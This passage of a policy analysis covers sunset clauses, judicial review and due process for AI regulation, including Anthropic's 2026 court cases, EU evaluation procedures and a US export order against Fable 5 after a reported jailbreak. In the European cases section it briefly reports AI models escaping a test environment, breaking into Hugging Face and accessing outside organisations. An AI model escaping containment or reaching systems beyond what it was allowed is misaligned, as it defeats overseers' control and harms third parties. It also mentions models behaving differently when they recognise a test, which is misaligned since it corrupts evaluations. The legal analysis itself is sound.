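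The surveillance continued anyway, because a transition clause keeps court approvals in force until they expire and the court had granted a one-year approval in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that in November supporters hoped to add an extension to the annual defence bill before the new Democratic majority, which would probably demand reforms, took over. More than 25 civil society groups objected that using the defence bill would avoid a proper debate, which a sunset clause is meant to force. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November.

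American states have tried sunsets on whole agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had adopted one by the early 1980s. About a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990 because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its law. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mostly of legislators, reviews each agency about every twelve years, and the agency closes unless the legislature continues it. Since the late 1970s, Texas has closed roughly 40 agencies and abolished about 50 more while moving their work elsewhere. About four in five agencies reviewed have survived, often with changes to their rules or leadership, so the threat of closure in Texas has mostly been a way to get agencies reformed.

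Texas politicians have also used the threat of closing agencies for other purposes. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up a bill to keep the state medical board and several other agencies open, in order to force action on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save the agencies. Two years later, legislators failed to agree on the future of the board that licenses plumbers, and the governor kept it open with emergency powers dating from Hurricane Harvey.

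### Choosing what happens at the deadline

Suppose Congress lets an agency delay the release of a dangerous AI model for up to 60 days and gives itself four years to decide whether the agency should keep that power. The main choice is what happens to the power if legislators do not agree by then.

| Rule | If legislators do not agree | Who benefits from deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Default lapse | The power ends | Developers and other opponents |
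| Default renewal | The power continues | The agency and its supporters |
| Staged renewal | The power shrinks, then ends | Neither side immediately |

The EU AI Act already uses default renewal for the European Commission's power to adjust certain technical rules, including the computing threshold for the most closely supervised models. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before it ends. In the United States, *Chadha* would prevent one chamber of Congress from blocking renewal alone. Stopping it would take a new law and probably a veto-proof majority, so default renewal would be close to a permanent grant of power.

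Letting the agency's power to delay releases lapse unless Congress renews it limits misuse but increases the risk to public safety, because a deadlock over an unrelated appointment could leave nobody able to delay a dangerous model. Staged renewal reduces that risk. For a year after a missed deadline, the agency might be able to delay only models well above the usual danger threshold, for up to 30 days, before the power ends entirely. Testing and incident reporting could be permanent, since they coerce companies less and Congress would need the results to decide about renewal. Emergency orders against a single model need much shorter limits, of days or weeks.

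Congress could also set the deadline for the spring after an election and have its own auditors report six months earlier, with a classified annex. A newly elected Congress would then decide, and supporters would find it harder to slip a renewal into a December defence bill. Staging has its own drawback, because a developer with a risky model could wait for the weaker year to release it.

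## Judicial review of decisions about AI

A deadline can end an abused power after several years, but a developer whose model an agency has just blocked needs a remedy within weeks. Developers usually seek one through judicial review, a court's power to test whether an oversight body acted lawfully, fairly and with adequate reasons. In 2026 two American courts reviewed the government's attempt to blacklist Anthropic and reached opposite results.

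### What a reviewing court asks

A reviewing court asks whether the law gave the body the power it used, whether the body followed the required procedure, and whether the evidence supports the body's reasons, but it does not make the decision again. It normally looks only at the administrative record, the file of material the body had when it decided.

In the earlier example, a model completed 52 of 100 simulated cyberattacks when the limit was 50. On a full appeal, judges could re-examine the tests and decide that the true score was 49. On judicial review, they would ask whether the law allowed this test and whether the agency had answered the developer's complaint that three of the tasks were faulty. If the agency had ignored the complaint, the court would usually send the decision back to the agency, which could then reach the same result with better reasons. The developer could therefore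 win in court and still not get its model released.

American courts generally review only final agency actions that have legal consequences. A CAISI report that a model is dangerous has no such consequences, so the developer probably could not challenge it, even if customers left as a result. Courts are also reluctant to review inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Judicial review is therefore much better at protecting developers from overzealous regulators than at protecting the public when regulators fail to act.

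### The American standards

The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. The Reagan administration had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because drivers might detach the belts. The Court ruled against the repeal because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Since the test covers repeals, a new president could not scrap an AI testing requirement without explaining why.

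Courts defer more to agencies on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided less than three weeks before *State Farm*, the Court reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction to its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would not leak. Nobody could prove this, but the Court upheld the assumption because the commission had considered the uncertainty and disclosed it. The Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. A judgment that an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon is a prediction of this kind.

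For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that rule. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although Congress can still expressly leave a term for the agency to define.

Suppose a law covers "frontier models" and the regulator applies it to a small model trained on a larger one's outputs. If the law says nothing more, a court will decide for itself whether the small model is covered. If the law says "as the agency defines by rule", the court will check only that the definition is well reasoned and stays within the limits Congress set. AI changes quickly, so legislators would do well to specify which terms the regulator should update.

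Some fines also require a jury under *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judge had imposed a $300,000 penalty on a hedge fund manager. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the penalty was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled fraud, which juries have tried for centuries. It did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency impose fines without a jury for breaches of new workplace safety duties. An AI agency could therefore probably fine a developer in-house for skipping a required test, but might need a jury if it accused the developer of lying about the results.

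Appeals courts applied *Jarkesy* differently in 2025, in cases about phone companies that had failed to protect customers' location data. One court threw out a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on AT&T. Two others upheld similar fines on AT&T's rivals, because a company could refuse to pay and get a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to consider the disagreement. Congress could avoid the issue by requiring an AI agency to seek its fines in federal court from the start, though each case would take longer.

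### The European route

A developer has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision the European Commission makes under the AI Act. The court can annul the decision for lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of EU law or misuse of powers. Judges allow the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but since *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) they have had to check that its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusions. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

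The courts have more power over fines. Article 101 of the Act gives them "unlimited jurisdiction", so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the Commission fined a developer with a turnover of €20 billion the maximum of 3 per cent, or €600 million, the judges could agree that the developer broke the law but reduce the fine to €200 million without sending the case back. If the Commission ordered a model to be withdrawn, they could annul the order or let it stand, but they could not rewrite it.

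Nobody has tested this route on a general-purpose model, because the Commission gained its powers over such models only in August 2026. Competition cases suggest it could be slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the fine's annulment became final in October 2024.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, the department would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency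 powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted an order to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation, on 3 March, relied on section 3252, which Congress enacted to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems.

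Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked all three actions in March. The final ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), came on 27 August. It describes a thin record in which the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum after both social media posts. In it, he warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

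Anthropic's staff stated under oath that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each model before use. The government offered no evidence to contradict this. It relied instead on the concern that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On free speech, the company had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. Lin found evidence of that motive in the posts and the memorandum, which attacked the company's public statements. The government then had to prove that it would have punished Anthropic even if the company had stayed quiet, and it could not. The department had accepted the two restrictions for years while giving Anthropic a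 security clearance, and the day after the designation Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The due process claim succeeded because the government damaged Anthropic's reputation and made it ineligible for contracts without first giving it a chance to respond. The company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin found no emergency that could excuse this, and thought a hearing would have mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models.

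Lin also found that the designation violated the statute. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which Lin read as covert action, not an open refusal of a contract term. Hegseth had to determine that milder measures would not work and tell Congress which ones the department had considered, but the record contained only a bare assertion. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, a post Michael did not hold. Lin found the decision arbitrary under *State Farm* too, and the haste and changing explanations suggested that the stated reason was a pretext. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

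Anthropic's claim that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded the president's powers, and so violated the separation of powers, failed completely. Anthropic mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent a president who exceeds his statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution. One of the statutory claims also failed against five agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

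Lin cancelled the designation and the ban on contractors, declared the government's actions unlawful and barred the agencies from carrying them out, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The department may still stop buying Claude by ordinary lawful means.

### The second case

Hegseth had also acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies can challenge decisions under that law only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring a second case there.

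In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic first asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion until the court had ruled. The judges refused on 8 April. They did not decide the legal questions, which they called "novel and difficult", but compared the harm on each side. In their view, Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas suspending the exclusion would have judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly and told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery.

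On 25 September the same three judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in an opinion also titled *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law is broader than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may manipulate a product, and it lets an agency delay notice in urgent national security cases. The majority found ample support for the department's decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and had given it a fair chance to object afterwards.

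Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the government's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Neither dispute is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was still pending in October. For now, the designation under section 3252 is void and the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

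### How far security claims weaken review

The different statutes explain only part of the contrast, because the two courts also judged similar facts differently. Lin found that when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the commercial version, and that Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. Lin also noted that Amodei had told the department before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to the disputed military use. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought that refusals and disputes of this sort gave the department good reason for doubt. It accepted a reasonable fear that the product might not perform, whereas Lin had looked for an articulable reason to expect sabotage.

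The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the more lenient approach. The institute, which backed the government in court, argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology is a danger even if it intends no harm, and that officials who answer to the president should make decisions about war. This is a strong argument for letting the military choose its suppliers, but a much weaker one for banning private dealings with Anthropic, a ban the government did not defend in either court.

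Anthropic objects in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what counts as a supply chain risk. Both have an interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. If a supplier's insistence on a safety limit can count as a security risk, other developers have a reason to drop their own limits.

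The exclusion that survived covers only work for the department, whereas the measures Lin struck down reached the whole government and much of the private economy. Judges seem to give security claims the most weight when the government is acting as a customer. An order taking a model off the market would be more like the measures Lin struck down. Two rulings are weak evidence for this pattern, and both could change on appeal.

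Security claims can also weaken the remedy after a company wins. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which the Defense Department had listed as a Chinese military company. According to Lin's order, the court held that the department should have given Hesai notice and the unclassified evidence before listing it, but left the listing in place while the department corrected its procedure.

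Export controls get the least judicial review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on public comment and judicial review, so a company cannot use *State Farm* to challenge a refused licence or a new control on chips or model weights. A company facing a fine from the Commerce Department can still demand a hearing first. A federal appeals court also held in 1992, under the previous law, that companies could argue that the government had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute. Those claims are much harder to win than a claim that the government's reasons were poor.

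The exemption presumably covers the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. If so, courts are least able to check the power that the American government has used most like a licence for AI. Congress wrote the exemption for trade in sensitive goods, and could restore ordinary review for orders that stop an American company from offering its own model, with closed hearings for secret evidence.

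### Slow rules and inexpert judges

The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that judicial review had helped to "ossify" American rule-making. Agencies that fear losing in court write longer justifications, avoid revising old rules and turn to informal guidance. The auto safety agency, a leading example, wrote fewer new standards and concentrated on recalls after several defeats in court in the 1970s, according to Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). An AI regulator that did the same would act only after models had caused harm.

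Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the theory on large sets of federal rules in two studies, published in 2010 and 2012. They found that agencies still issued many rules, most of them fairly quickly, and that procedural requirements did not generally slow them. They concluded that ossification was neither serious nor widespread. But most federal rules are minor, and a count of published rules omits any that agencies were deterred from proposing.

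Important safety rules can take far longer. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years, on average, to issue each standard since 1981. Its experts attributed this partly to the demanding judicial review that applies to those standards, and partly to changing priorities and other procedures. Review therefore probably does little to delay routine rules but can badly delay contested ones, and most rules for frontier models would be contested. Congress could reduce the delay by setting short deadlines for lawsuits and by letting a rule stay in force while the agency fixes a minor flaw in its reasoning.

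The complaint that judges don't understand the science predates AI regulation. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol, two D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about how courts should respond to this problem. David Bazelon thought that judges who could not assess technical evidence should insist on procedures that let experts challenge one another. Harold Leventhal thought that judges had to learn enough to tell whether the agency's reasoning made sense. Two years later, in *Vermont Yankee*, the Supreme Court stopped judges from adding procedures that no law required. Any requirement that AI testers face questions from rival experts before a decision will therefore have to come from Congress.

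### Whether the evidence is true

Record review has a further weakness when the evidence is an AI test. A judge can confirm that the agency read the test report and that its decision follows from it, but cannot easily tell whether the report is accurate. The testers may have given the model too few attempts, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. A court would therefore uphold a carefully reasoned decision even if the report behind it was wrong, and might overturn a poorly explained one even if the report was accurate.

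In the California case that Anthropic won, Lin accepted that the company cannot alter an installed model. She relied on statements from its employees that the government did not dispute, and no neutral expert checked them. The claim is probably true, since the department runs the models on its own systems and had strong reason to contradict it. But a court would also have accepted a false claim that nobody challenged.

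Trial judges can appoint neutral experts but seldom do, and an appeals court reviewing a closed record has little use for them. The secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has a list of outside advisers with security clearances, some of whom have technical expertise, and Congress could give courts hearing AI cases a similar list. Congress could also require sworn statements from the people who ran a test, with penalties for false ones, although this would deter lies and not honest mistakes.

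A more useful rule would require the agency to keep everything needed to repeat the test, including the exact version of the model, the tasks, the settings and the full logs. If the developer disputed the score, the court could have a second laboratory repeat the test from these records. The judge could then compare the two results without having to understand the test. Repeating the test would take time and give more people access to a dangerous model, so a court should probably order it only when the disputed score could change the outcome of the case.

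## Fair procedure and emergency orders

An emergency order can do most of its damage before a court rules on it. The US government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models kept them offline for 18 days and ended without a court ruling. In a dispute that short, the developer depends mostly on the government's own procedure.

### What due process requires

Due process has five parts. An agency that wants to block a model should tell the developer what it plans and under which rule, show its evidence, let the developer respond, have someone who is still open to persuasion make the decision, and give reasons for it. Leaving out one part can make the others less useful. For example, a developer that never sees the test logs can't point out faulty tasks, even in a long hearing.

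American courts decide how much procedure a party is owed with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after letting him respond in writing, but offered an oral hearing only afterwards. The US Supreme Court called due process "flexible" and weighed three things:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it;
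3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

The Court ruled against Eldridge in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The decision to end disability benefits rested mostly on medical reports, which the Court thought fairly reliable, and a claimant who won the later hearing received full back payments.

Some judges and economists write the test as an inequality. An extra step is worth having if r × L > C, where r is the reduction in the chance of a mistake, L is the loss a mistake causes and C is what the step costs the public. Suppose a three-day hearing before a block would cut the chance of wrongly blocking a model from 20 to 15 per cent, and a wrongful block would cost $40 million. The hearing is then worth 0.05 × $40 million, or $2 million. If leaving a possibly dangerous model in use for those three days would cost the public more than that, the agency should block first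 and hold the hearing afterwards.

Courts have long allowed the government to act first and hold a hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's inspectors destroy poultry they considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterward. But the hearing must come soon enough to help. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the procedure unconstitutional, because the trainer could have served the whole penalty before anyone decided his appeal. A blocked developer is in a similar position, and an early hearing matters more for it than for Eldridge because it usually cannot recover its losses from the government.

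### How the EU tests a model and hears its developer

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out in advance the procedure the European Commission follows when it evaluates general-purpose models and fines their providers.

To test a model, the Commission issues a decision stating what access it wants and by when. It can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whatever access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the testers' work, as far as that is necessary to protect the evaluation, because a developer that could read the test questions might adjust the model to pass.

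Outside experts may do the testing. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with AI providers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the objection can end the appointment only if the developer "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

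Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The draft allowed only 14 days. *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from the technology trade group CCIA Europe, had asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

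The developer can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, but they may not show it to the developer. This protects rivals' secrets but makes the process somewhat less accurate, because the employees who built the model are the most likely to spot a flaw in a test of it. Neither the developer nor these outside specialists can see the Commission's internal documents.

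### Blocking a model before the case opens

The most disputed part of the regulation is Article 5(3), on interim measures, which are urgent, provisional orders made before the full case is decided. If a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening proceedings for a fine. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

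CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete this power. It argued that the AI Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, which are finished products, and not against the underlying models. It also argued that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to its parent law. It warned that a block could disable many products built on the model, and might be impossible to carry out once a developer has published the weights. It also objected that the article gives developers no right to be heard. If the power stayed, CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to have to show a "direct and immediate" risk.

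The main argument for the power is that the ordinary procedure could be too slow. An evaluation, preliminary findings and 21 days for a reply could take months, while a model that helps people attack hospitals could do its harm in a day. Competition law also offers a precedent. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures, although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to matter. The AI Act already lets the Commission require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

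Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, so the missing hearing is less serious than it looks. Under that law, authorities normally hear a company before acting. If urgency prevents this, they must hear it as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

The missing end date is a better objection. In competition cases, an interim measure must apply for a specified period, which the Commission can renew, and the threatened damage must be irreparable as well as serious. Article 5(3) requires neither a time limit nor irreparable damage. The Commission could fix the missing time limit by writing an expiry date into every order.

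### The first European cases

The Commission may soon use the procedure against OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and asked them for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

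Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, since both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report includes the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. If the Commission issues preliminary findings, the companies can see which reading it relies on and respond before any fine. Neither report mentions a plan to take a model off the market,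 so these cases would probably not test Article 5(3).

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

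The letter did not give details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards, and had received only verbal evidence of it. The source turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

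**Legal basis.** The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one unprecedented in breadth. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule fits poorly with a ban on foreigners from every country.

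It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the weights never leave the company's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and a bill to extend the law to remote access was still pending in Congress.

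David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the order was a last resort because the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and did not need review by other departments. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler named CAISI as the unit that makes such assessments but did not say whether it had tested the jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter.

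Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. In later tests, it found that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could produce the same exploit. These are the company's own results, but others can easily check them.

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom were among those who signed a public letter against it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal basis plausible and the facts unclear, and warned that a ban on foreign staff could shut out researchers needed to fix the problem.

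In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to respond, who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria. These questions cover nearly every part of due process, though the letter doesn't use the term.

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos again, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable stayed offline until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped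 more harmless requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the two weeks as work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is not a standard another developer could apply.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the president's voluntary testing scheme. The order may therefore influence other developers even though no court has decided whether it was lawful.

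If Sacks is right, Anthropic had some warning and a chance to act. But it received no written evidence, no hearing before someone other than the officials behind the order, and no stated test for getting its models back. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models if a statute sets a fair and transparent process.

### Secret evidence

A government may have good reasons to withhold part of its evidence, such as an informant's name. The leading American case on withholding evidence is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training site. On the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. Ralls had met the committee and submitted evidence, but it never learned what the committee was worried about,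 so it could not respond.

The court held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the president decided. Judge Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's supply-chain case in 2026, wrote the opinion. As the law firm Morgan Lewis noted at the time, the government can still withhold classified evidence, and a company cannot challenge the president's finding that it is a threat. The government later gave Ralls the unclassified documents, and the two sides settled in 2015.

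An AI developer might find *Ralls* harder to use against an export order. Ralls owned property in Oregon, but the Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could have answered that the June order also cut off its American customers.

Britain has gone further with classified evidence. Since 1997 it has used special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material and argue for the excluded party in a closed hearing. After seeing the material, they generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. Canada adopted special advocates in 2008, after its Supreme Court ruled that closed hearings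 were unfair without them.

A special advocate in an AI case would also need an engineer. The best argument against the June order was that weaker models could write the same exploit. Anthropic could test this only after it had seen the report, and a lawyer reading the report alone in a secure room might not have thought to try. The government has less reason to hide a jailbreak from the model's developer than to hide an informant from a terrorism suspect, because the developer needs the details to fix the vulnerability. An agency could usually black out the source and hand over the prompts. Where the evidence has to stay secret, the developer's employees with security clearances could attend the closed hearing.

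### A timeline for an emergency order

The surface mining law of 1977 gives Congress a working model for emergency orders. A federal inspector can stop a dangerous mine at once. The owner can ask for temporary relief, and officials must answer within five days. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing near the mine. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981).

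The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, has similar deadlines but no expiry date. It would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to shut down a model after a serious incident. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, during which the order would stay in force. The secretary would then have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but outside court the secretary would judge complaints about their own order. The bill applies only after an incident outside testing, such as an AI system causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage, so it would not have covered the jailbreak of Fable.

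An order to block a dangerous release could instead follow this timeline:

| Time | Step | If the step does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A named official orders the narrowest block that removes the danger | No block |
| 24 hours | The agency sends the developer its reasons and evidence, including the exact prompts | The order lapses |
| Day 3 | The developer answers before a panel that had no part in the order | The order lapses, unless the developer declined to appear |
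| Day 10 | A second laboratory repeats the test and tries it on rival models | The panel may allow seven more days, once |
| Day 14 | The panel renews the order with written reasons | The order lapses |

When an emergency order lapses, only that order ends, whereas a sunset clause ends a whole power. The order's time limit should pause while the developer withholds the model, since the developer could otherwise delay until the order lapsed. After one or two renewals, the agency should have to start an ordinary case. The president could probably dismiss the panel's members, so a developer would still need quick access to a court. The commission that Sunstein proposes could also issue emergency orders and would need similar limits.

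Under this timeline, Anthropic would have had the Amazon report by the evening of 13 June, and the second laboratory would have checked the claim about weaker models by 22 June. The panel might still have kept Fable offline until the new filter was ready, but it would have had to explain why.

### How deadlines change the errors

An agency can wrongly block a safe model or wrongly release a dangerous one. Suppose it issues 100 emergency orders, 20 of them against models that really are dangerous, and each order lapses at the deadline unless a retest confirms the danger. A three-day retest misses 40 per cent of the dangerous models and flags 20 per cent of the safe ones as dangerous. With 14 days, both error rates fall to 10 per cent, and with 30 days to 5 per cent. These rates are invented, but it is plausible that extra time helps less and less.

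| Deadline | Dangerous models released | Safe models still blocked | Days lost by safe models before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 8 | 16 | 240 |
| 14 days | 2 | 8 | 1,120 |
| 30 days | 1 | 4 | 2,400 |

Moving the deadline from 3 days to 14 keeps six more dangerous models off the market but delays safe models by a total of 880 more days. That is justified if one dangerous release does more harm than about 147 days without a safe model. Moving it from 14 days to 30 stops only one more dangerous model and adds another 1,280 days of delay, so the harm from a dangerous release would have to be nearly nine times that threshold. Both calculations understate the value of waiting because they leave out the safe models that a better retest would clear.

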